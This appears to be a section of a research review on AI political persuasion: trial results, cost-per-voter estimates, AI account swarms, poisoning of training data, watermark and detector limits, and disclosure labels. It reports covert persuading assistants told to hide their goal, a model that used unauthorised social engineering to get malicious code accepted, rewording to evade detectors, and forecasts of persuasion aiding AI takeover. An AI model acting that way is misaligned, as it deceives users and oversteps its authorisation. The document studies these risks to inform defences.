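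In both cases the chain automates targeting but keeps the advertisement out of the assistant's text. The e-book trial tested a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books itself, so its result doesn't apply to a labelled box under an answer. It is better evidence of what a company could gain by putting advertisements in the assistant's answers.

Personal news digests combine selection, narration and targeting for a single reader. ChatGPT's Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, researches topics overnight and presents short updates in the morning. It chooses them using the person's past conversations, their feedback and, if they allow it, their email and calendar. The recipient asks for the digest and can tell it what to cover, so it is quite different from the messages that Ines and Walter got. But software still selects the content, writes it and times its delivery, without an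 editor reviewing it first.

*The Washington Post* tried something similar in December 2025 with AI-made podcasts based on its own journalism, letting listeners choose the subjects and hosts. The news site Semafor reported that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed the paper's standards in internal tests, and that early episodes contained invented quotations. Staff noticed those errors because they knew the original articles, but a consistent bias in which stories a digest selects would be harder to catch.

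## From effects in experiments to influence over populations

In most persuasion trials, researchers pay participants for their attention. A campaign has to find its own audience, and most of the people it contacts will ignore it. A 10-point effect in a trial therefore doesn't mean that a campaign would raise support across a city by 10 points.

A rough estimate for a population multiplies four numbers:

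Lasting changes = people contacted × share who pay attention × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose the levy campaign invites a million residents to talk to its chatbot and 1% accept. The conversations raise support by 5 percentage points, and half of that remains on polling day:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 250

| What changes | Lasting changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 |
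| 0.2% pay attention | 50 |
| 10% pay attention | 2,500 |
| The effect is 1 point | 50 |
| The effect is 20 points | 1,000 |
| 15% of the effect lasts | 75 |
| All of the effect lasts | 500 |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but some can grow much more than others. If nobody's opinion ever reverted, the campaign's gain would only double. An effect of 20 points, about the largest that chatbots have achieved in trials, would quadruple the gain. Attention could in principle rise a hundredfold.

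The numbers also depend on one another. Nearly everyone who opens an app may see a one-line post, but one line will usually change a person's views less than a nine-minute conversation would. The 1% who agree to discuss a transport levy with a chatbot probably care about it already, and they may be harder to persuade than the average trial participant.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this process costs. The researchers first ran a trial in which either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a teacher in a three-minute video argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then spent money to find out what it costs to get someone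 to talk to a chatbot.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from the research website Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

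The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* puts the range for chatbots at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The chatbots' cost advantage depends on the assumption that the video would lose almost all of its effect outside an experiment, while the chatbots would lose none. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. If advertisements kept just over 2% of their trial effect, they would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods. At 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. However, Chen and colleagues later found that newer chatbots were much more persuasive than campaign advertisements. If that lead lasted for five weeks, it would cut the chatbots' costs by roughly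 a third.

Advertisements are also easier to scale, because they play whether or not the viewer is interested. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered a $1 reward, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes, whereas a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people.

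By the paper's figures, though, the two methods gain similar numbers of votes per million people who see the advertisement, 500 on YouTube and about 440 on Meta. This similarity again depends on the 1% assumption. With the median expert's 14%, YouTube would gain 7,000 votes per million.

### Inside an assistant that people already use

An operator who controls a feed or an assistant doesn't have to invite anybody. If a feed with a million users moved opinion by half a point and half of that shift lasted, it would produce 2,500 lasting changes, ten times as many as the levy campaign's invitations did.

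*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested the same idea in an assistant. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built one with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

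Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue its position on basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen it because it touches on jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

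Low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Among people who did receive the intended argument, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. A brief aside may be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

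Even the weak effect, though too small to matter much to any one user, could decide a close election if a popular assistant produced it. One point among a million users is 10,000 people, or 5,000 if half the effect lasts, which is twenty times the levy campaign's gain. This figure is very uncertain, because the interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

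Such a company would also risk losing customers. Users of the covert assistant were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.12 SD. They didn't detectably trust or use it less during the eight weeks, so any loss of customers might come too late to stop a short campaign.

### How long a changed opinion lasts

Most of these trials concern policies that many people rarely think about, but a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change voters' choice of candidate. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The model was instructed to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated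 preferences. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The chatbots moved voters, including those who supported the other candidate, several times as far as typical political advertisements do, so strong party loyalty evidently doesn't prevent persuasion. About a third of the change remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

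Other trials also found that much of the effect faded but some of it lasted.

| Trial | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Side experiment on social media, in the covert assistant study | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *Levers* experiments | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, share who supported the policy | 5 weeks | about 38% |
| Chen and colleagues, average of three attitude questions | 5 weeks | 57% |
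| Trial against expert persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 15% |

The levy example's assumption that half the effect lasts is therefore reasonable for a few weeks, but it overestimates what remains after half a year. The effects of Chen and colleagues' chatbot and video faded at almost the same rate, so opinions formed in conversation may last no longer than opinions formed by watching a good video.

A campaign only needs its effect to last until people vote. A message that reaches a voter five weeks beforehand may lose half its effect by then, while one that arrives the evening before could keep nearly all of it. A targeting system that chooses when to deliver each message can take advantage of this.

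Repetition might also offset the fading, but weekly surveys over the first seven weeks of the covert assistant study found no detectable effect and no upward trend. The UK AI Security Institute's four-week study of repeated contact examined emotional attachment. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and that a moderately relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment. This doesn't show that attached users change their politics, but a chatbot that people keep returning to would get their attention more easily.

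### The swing that didn't appear

Simon thinks persuasiveness is easier to achieve than getting people's attention or changing opinions they already hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies now have better-than-human persuaders, the effects should be visible somewhere, but finds almost none.

Tadepalli's best evidence comes from text-message chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign targeted a million voters, those rates would produce 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. If support rose by 5 points among everyone who replied and half of that increase lasted, the campaign would gain 425 supporters. If only the long exchanges had this effect, it would gain between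 43 and 85.

Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because advertisements lack the conversation that made chatbots so persuasive in trials. Polling errors also have many causes, and the final polls would already have reflected any support the advertisements had gained by then.

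A third piece of evidence is the poor record of covert campaigns. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. A Russian operation later reached 5, but AI contributed little to its spread.

The research group Forethought reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch accepts that models beat experts in short text conversations but rates AI persuasion in the broad sense somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. The broad sense includes building relationships, holding attention and starting movements, which the trials didn't measure. With moderate uncertainty, Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the trials. In a December article, Linch adds that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models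 about as much as other office workers do. If the models already matched professionals at much of this work, they would probably have spread as quickly there as in software engineering.

### What nobody would see

Polls that show no swing are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in support, a pollster would need two perfectly random samples of about 39,000 people each, while an ordinary poll has about a thousand. Even if the pollster found the change, they couldn't tell from the polls alone whether a chatbot, the economy or a scandal had caused it.

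Known operations are also a biased sample. Investigators are more likely to catch a careless operator, such as the one whose websites published the instructions given to its model. A campaign that changed minds without leaving such traces might never appear in the record. This is a good reason not to treat the record as complete, but it isn't evidence that successful campaigns exist.

Some kinds of covert influence should be easier to find than others. If an assistant favours one side, the bias has to show in its answers, so outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change. They can't do this with private messages to Walter, or easily with a thousand accounts with different writing styles.

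### Coordinated accounts and false majorities

The population estimate counts people who receive an argument. People also form opinions from what others seem to think, so their views can change without any single conversation persuading them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article published in *Science* in 2026, bases much of its warning on this. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms.

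Suppose a resident starts at 50% and treats each neighbour's support for the levy as weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.1. Ten independent neighbours would raise belief to 1.1¹⁰ ÷ (1.1¹⁰ + 1) = 72%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they provide no more evidence than one neighbour would, and justify 52% at most. The resident errs by counting one source ten times, and no single post has to be especially persuasive. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* also suggests that the main risk may be scale, speed and coordination rather than the strength of individual messages.

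The historical evidence is less alarming. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency relied on human staff, who cost more and adapt more slowly than AI accounts. They expect swarms of these accounts to map social networks, join vulnerable communities and continually test variations of a message.

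However, cheaper labour removes only one of the limits. Producing a hundred times as many posts wouldn't by itself get them in front of the other 99% of users. Swarms would have to gain followers or manipulate the ranking software, and most AI-run accounts exposed so far have done neither on a large scale. Schroeder and colleagues present the routes to harm as conditional, and nobody has yet measured a swarm's effect on a real population.

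*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) is also mainly about the future. Linch still places current models within the human range of persuasive ability, but argues that later ones could exceed the best human persuaders and that this would help an AI system take power from people. Linch expects some of this influence to work through expectations. For example, if each general in an army believes that the others support a coup, that belief can lead them all to support it. The present lack of population effects is little evidence for or against this forecast, which depends on how fast models improve. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

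Influence over one well-placed person can also matter more than influence over thousands, even though that person would count only once in the population estimate. The AI Security Institute describes a test in summer 2026 in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

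### When both sides have a chain

If the levy's opponents run an equally good chain, the two sides' gains could cancel out. The supporters would win 250 residents, the opponents would win 250 back, and the result would stay the same. Both sides would need similar budgets and reach, and similarly effective arguments.

Even then, the effects cancel out only on average. If Ines hears only from supporters and Walter only from opponents, average support may not change while their views move further apart.

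Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning chains could neutralise malicious ones. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and an honest campaign can't invent witnesses or pose as somebody else. Experimental evidence partly supports this concern. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and accurate arguments had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it.

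Later corrections reversed the damage, though, and arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief. Those arguments also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for the conspiracy had little effect on the posts. False beliefs might therefore spread less readily from the first listener to others. But a correction only works on people who receive it, so honest campaigns, like dishonest ones, must compete for limited attention.

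*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which networks of 18 to 42 AI agents discussed policy statements for ten rounds. The agents generally moved towards the view of a single persuader, but when two persuaders took opposite sides, the agents ended close to the opinion that the underlying model gave when asked without any social context.

The simulation does not show that rival campaigns return human voters to their original views. The views the agents settled on came from their model's training, and all the agents in a run used the same model. Walter's views depend on his shop, a sister whose opinion he trusts and his memory of the last transport project. The researchers designed the simulation to study how influence travels between AI agents, and it is much better evidence about that than about an electorate.

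### Fraud, distrust and separate facts

A fraudster needs to persuade far fewer people than an election campaign does, because each victim can lose a large sum. If a million people receive a message, 1% reply and 1% of those send $2,000, the fraudster has 100 victims and $200,000. A hundred extra votes would rarely change the result of a city referendum. Other operators also don't have to move public opinion. The AI Security Institute cites reports of state-linked workers who used AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and of extremist groups that used it to expand recruitment.

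Manipulation can also do damage when it fails to persuade. Once people know that many accounts may be fake, they may stop believing the real ones. If Ines complains online that the levy would take a larger share of poorer households' income, supporters could dismiss her as a bot. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads this doubt. Ordinary users could then lose influence to celebrities and officials, whose identities are easier to verify. Distrustful users might also return to professional news outlets, so the overall effect on public debate is hard to predict.

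Swarms could also leave people with fewer facts in common by giving each community a different account of the same event. Operators can also try to influence the assistants that people use to check such accounts. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit, and conclude that it mainly targets the software that collects training data for language models. A site with almost no human readers could therefore affect what an assistant tells millions of people, although Schroeder and colleagues don't measure how much of this material ends up in the answers.

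An AI assistant can harm people's judgment even when no one is running a campaign. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, reports that the potential for an assistant to undermine users' judgment appears to be increasing. Opinion polls may never show this harm. If an assistant talked half of its undecided users into supporting the levy and the other half into opposing it, both sides would gain equally, even though none of those users had reached their own conclusion.

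## Technical and platform safeguards at each stage

Finding A4, the two years of roadworks, was left out of Walter's message at the selecting stage. A safeguard could catch the omission at that stage, in the finished text, at delivery or on Walter's phone. The campaign could fix the problem most easily but has the least incentive to do so.

### Safeguards for selecting

A platform can let users choose how it ranks their feeds, for instance by date or by an outside group's formula. The trials described earlier give limited support for this. Ranking by users' stated wishes barely reduced attacks on the other side, and turning off X's algorithm did not change political views. The choice wouldn't have helped Walter, because his message came directly from the campaign.

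A platform can also favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. X does this for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts. Its software fits a model to users' ratings of the notes:

Rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics, and X shows a note to everyone only if the quality term is high enough.

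A feed could rank posts in a similar way. Suppose three-quarters of the people who rate posts about the levy oppose it. 90% of opponents and 10% of supporters approve of a post that calls supporters thieves, while 55% of opponents and 65% of supporters approve of the budget office's summary. The angry post ranks higher on overall approval, 70% to 57.5%, but the summary ranks higher, 60% to 50%, if the feed gives the two camps equal weight.

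But a bridging feed ranks posts by agreement, not truth. It could bury finding A2, that poorer households would pay a larger share of their income, because that finding might please only the levy's opponents. An operator with enough fake accounts could also pose as both camps to fake agreement. The closest evidence for feeds is the small warming effect that Piccardi and colleagues found, but they ranked posts by hostility rather than agreement.

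The campaign's selecting system could instead attach a line to its output, such as "four of ten findings, chosen to support the levy", with a link to the rest. This would help Walter directly, since knowing the filter's rule cut a reader's belief from 84% to 60.5% in the earlier calculation. The line won't help if the campaign omits it, the narrating system cuts it for length, or Walter ignores it.

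Outsiders can check a news assistant for omissions without its owner's help. If they ask for 100 summaries, each covering four of the same ten findings, and the assistant selects without bias, each finding should appear in about 40 summaries, give or take ten. If A4 appeared in only 15, that would be a reason to investigate. Because a good summary should favour important findings, the testers would have to compare findings of similar importance on the two sides.

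### Tests and rules for the narrating model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for manipulation, and covers nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers measure how often the model uses manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. Measuring these separately is sensible, because manipulative tactics don't always make a model more effective. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, a model with a hidden aim was no more effective when it also had a list of psychological tactics.

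Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro. A review of the company's safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

The levy texts would probably pass the test for manipulative cues, since they contain true findings and no threats or flattery. The second measure could detect that the texts change opinions, but not whether readers changed their minds for good reasons. A developer's test also doesn't cover what an operator does with a model running on the operator's own machines.

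Rules against deception have the same gap. A developer can train a model to refuse to lie, but El and Zou's models became somewhat less accurate under competition despite instructions to stay truthful. The levy's narrating system could follow such a rule and still mislead Walter, because it never received A4. A more useful rule would require the model to tell readers how its material was selected, which means the selecting system must pass on that information along with the findings.

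Source links are easier to add, and any operator can do it. A link to the budget office's report would put Walter one click away from A4. But in the audit by the EBU and the BBC, 31% of AI answers had serious sourcing problems. Links also help less with operators who have something to hide, such as CopyCop, which instructed its model to remove any mention of other media.

### Marks of origin

A company that makes an image generator can mark the generator's images by storing a note in the file's metadata, attaching a signed record of how the file was made, or hiding a pattern in the pixels. A platform that reads the mark can then label the post as AI-generated.

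For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. In September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools, and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. After 24 hours, Instagram had labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, or 61% overall. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which used fewer tools, Instagram labelled only 14%, so platforms may be improving. But when the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read, so someone who reposts such a file elsewhere may pass it on unmarked.

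The researchers also examined 500 public posts, found by searching for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and some terms about AI. Of the posts they judged to be deepfakes (realistic generated or altered images and videos that could pass for genuine), the platform had labelled only 33%. The exact share is uncertain because the sample was small and people can't always tell what is generated.

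Partial labelling can itself cause harm. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which people found unlabelled items more credible once other items carried warnings, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labelling generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated, but it also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with generated ones.

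Marks work less well on text. Metadata disappears when somebody copies and pastes a paragraph, and a second model can remove a hidden statistical pattern by rewording the text. Even if the mark on Walter's message were perfect, he would learn from it only that a machine wrote the message.

### Detecting AI text

A detector analyses the wording itself, so it doesn't need a watermark. Until recently this required specialised software. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose models a document and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of texts written entirely by AI, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. One member of the team works for Pangram.

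Other results are less reassuring. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), two commercial detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written versions of research abstracts after a tool had reworded them to evade detection.

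Suppose a city newspaper checks 100,000 comments about the levy, of which AI wrote 1,000. The table applies these rates.

| Detector catches | Detector flags human text | AI comments caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 99% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 970 | 495 | 66% |
| 4%, after rewording | 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The last row combines results from different detectors. Karr and colleagues used an older version of Pangram, and newer versions may be better at detecting reworded AI text. Small tests also leave the error rate uncertain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size.

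Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder to classify. When Karr and colleagues had a model polish human abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the abstracts' age. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds that GPTZero's false positives rise about tenfold if a reader counts "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as positives. If Ines had a chatbot tidy up her complaint about the levy, a strict newspaper might delete it and leave the campaign's reworded comments up.

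Detection can also help trace an operator. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model that Desai and colleagues tested did so for more than 35% of texts from the other eight developers' models. The same skill threatens privacy, because a targeting system could use it to connect an anonymous complaint to a profile. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the usernames of 69% of very active Reddit users from a single comment.

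### Safeguards for targeting

Platforms can forbid advertisers from selecting people by sensitive traits such as religion, health or ethnicity. This stops the most direct abuse, but it doesn't prevent selection by proxy. The wording of an advertisement alone also changed the share of men who saw it in tests by El Fraihi and colleagues. The rule wouldn't have protected Walter, because the campaign used his shop and his commute, which few people would call sensitive.

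A minimum audience size makes it harder to send a message to one person. If a platform sets the minimum at 1,000 and only 60 people own shops on a town's main street, a campaign aimed at those owners has to write for a wider group. It could still reach one owner by uploading that person's address with 999 addresses of people who never log in. The platform could prevent this by counting only active users, but the limit doesn't apply to emails or chatbot conversations, where every message can go to a single person.

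Public archives of political advertisements let outsiders see what different groups receive. A journalist who compared Ines's and Walter's texts would notice that neither mentions a cost. An archive needs to include each advertisement's exact text, sponsor and dates, and the audience that saw it as well as the one the sponsor requested. It must also be searchable in bulk, because software can assemble many versions of an advertisement. Archives show only what passes through a platform's advertising system, so CopyCop's articles and the Reddit replies would not have appeared in one.

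### Following finding A4 through the chain

A log of the whole chain could connect Walter's profile to A4, which none of the checks on single stages does. Each finding gets an identifier when it enters the chain, and every stage records what it received, what it passed on and which version of its software made the decision.

| Stage | Finding F3 (less traffic) | Finding A4 (roadworks) |
|---|---|---|
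| Source | Budget office report | Budget office report |
| Selecting | In the top four, passed on | Outside the top four, dropped |
| Narrating | In the text about roads | Not received |
| Targeting | Sent to Walter on Sunday evening | Not sent to anybody |

An auditor could search this log for findings that never reached anyone, or for owners of shops near the roadworks who did not receive A4. If several firms run the stages, they all have to keep the same identifiers. They can replace names with codes so that the auditor doesn't need to know who Walter is. However, an operator can falsify its records, and one that runs a covert campaign won't share them. Salvi and colleagues note that a shopping assistant is hard to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

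Auditors can use test accounts without the platform's cooperation. They set up accounts that differ in one respect, such as one for a shopkeeper and one for a cleaner, and compare what each receives. If an assistant mentions A4 to 40% of cleaners and 20% of shopkeepers, auditors need about 80 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues used fresh accounts to collect 10,722 posts, partly because the platforms' official research access leaves out AI labels. But fresh accounts have no history, so they can miss behaviour that depends on how a user has responded before. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who rewarded it, and a test account would have to resemble those users to reveal this.

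To measure a chain's effect, its operator has to leave some people out at random. Suppose a campaign has profiles of 100,000 residents and sends nothing to 10,000 of them. If everyone later answered a survey, comparing the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-percentage-point change in support. If only a tenth answered, the change would have to be about 4.7 points for the same chance of detection. The people left out may also hear the campaign's arguments from neighbours, which would make its effect look smaller.

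The same method can separate the effects of the stages. A neutral and a campaign version of each of the three systems make eight possible chains. Assigning residents to these chains at random would show whether small pushes add up. In their trial of promoted e-books, Salvi and colleagues randomised the items instead. They chose the sponsored fifth of the catalogue by chance, so a sponsored share of choices above 20% revealed steering. A shopping platform could run this check continuously, and a regulator could ask for the result. The check measures how much people's choices moved but doesn't show whether the steering method was fair.

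Someone must also be accountable for what these checks find. In the levy example, that should be the campaign, since it can stop all three systems. A named person at the campaign would need access to the full log and the authority to halt a mailing.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is the most popular safeguard and the one researchers have tested most, but it can make people less guarded. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. A language model wrote the partner's replies for everyone, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI changed their minds more and argued less, using fewer words such as "but" and "however" and giving fewer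 reasons for their own view.

In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it, and so didn't rehearse the reasons that would have strengthened their own opinion. Consistent with this explanation, the AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it could change its mind and when they were told to persuade it, and it disappeared when they received a one-way message they couldn't answer.

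Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments with similar results. People were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI, which they considered better informed and less intent on persuading them. This openness does not necessarily mean that they changed their minds.

Other trials have had different results. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue against people's conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 among those who thought it was a person. The researchers had predicted the reverse. They found no clear difference between the two groups in how much people argued back. They had excluded 87 participants who doubted that their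 partner was human, which could have biased the comparison, although those participants held similar beliefs at the start.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design with 955 people and a wider range of beliefs. The model was equally persuasive whether it was presented as an AI or an expert. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans one written message about a policy. The message moved support by 9.7 points on average, and its effect did not differ significantly between an AI label, a human label and no label.

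The result from Gallegos and colleagues fits Tomaino's account, since nobody could reply to the message. The two conspiracy trials are harder to reconcile with it. The stakes may matter, since people who don't care much about morning exercise may let an AI's argument pass, while people with firm beliefs about a pandemic may distrust the source. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that attitudes to AI have become more negative since the earlier trials. Boissin and colleagues tested the labels on conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims, and the labels made no significant difference for either. But they didn't compare trivial topics with ones that matter a lot to people, so the role of the stakes is still a guess.

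These trials mostly compare an AI with a supposed human, whereas a disclosure rule usually adds a label where there was none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that change in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, the week before an EU disclosure duty took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label throughout. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

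| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone had no effect, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions cut the effect by half, and people who saw them reported arguing back more, as Tomaino's explanation would predict. They also thought worse of the campaign, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their aims voluntarily.

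It is unclear how well this would carry over to ordinary use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which people had proved easy to persuade, and people may stop reading a notice they see every day. The operator also writes the disclosure, so somebody has to check it against the real instructions.

Disclosure did much less in the e-book trial. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, the share of people who chose a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of 1. Halving the chatbot's effect would have required a fall of more than 20 points. People may not mind a sponsored recommendation when the book is free. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%, but also made the steering harder to notice.

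The disclosure "an AI wrote this" would therefore be nearly useless to Walter. A more specific one, such as "We told an AI to win your vote and gave it four findings out of ten", might lead him to look for the other six.

### Warnings, training and a checking assistant

The simplest way to help users protect themselves is to warn them, but warnings seem to change what people think of a system more than how it affects them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) finds that labels lower ratings of accuracy but have limited wider effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less than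 people who saw no warning, by up to 0.18 SD, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

A small benefit remains possible, because the intervals for how right people felt extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 SD, and the researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 SD. The warnings about microtargeting that Carrella and colleagues tested, described earlier, also did not eliminate the targeted advertisements' advantage.

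Inoculation training shows people manipulative techniques in advance so that they recognise them later. A short lesson is probably not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief course in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT. Tomaino's results suggest, more specifically, teaching people to argue back. But arguing also protects mistaken opinions, and it is a poor way to check facts. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a model's answer, the model defended it harder. MIT Sloan advises organisations to check outputs outside the conversation and to have separate AI agents judge them.

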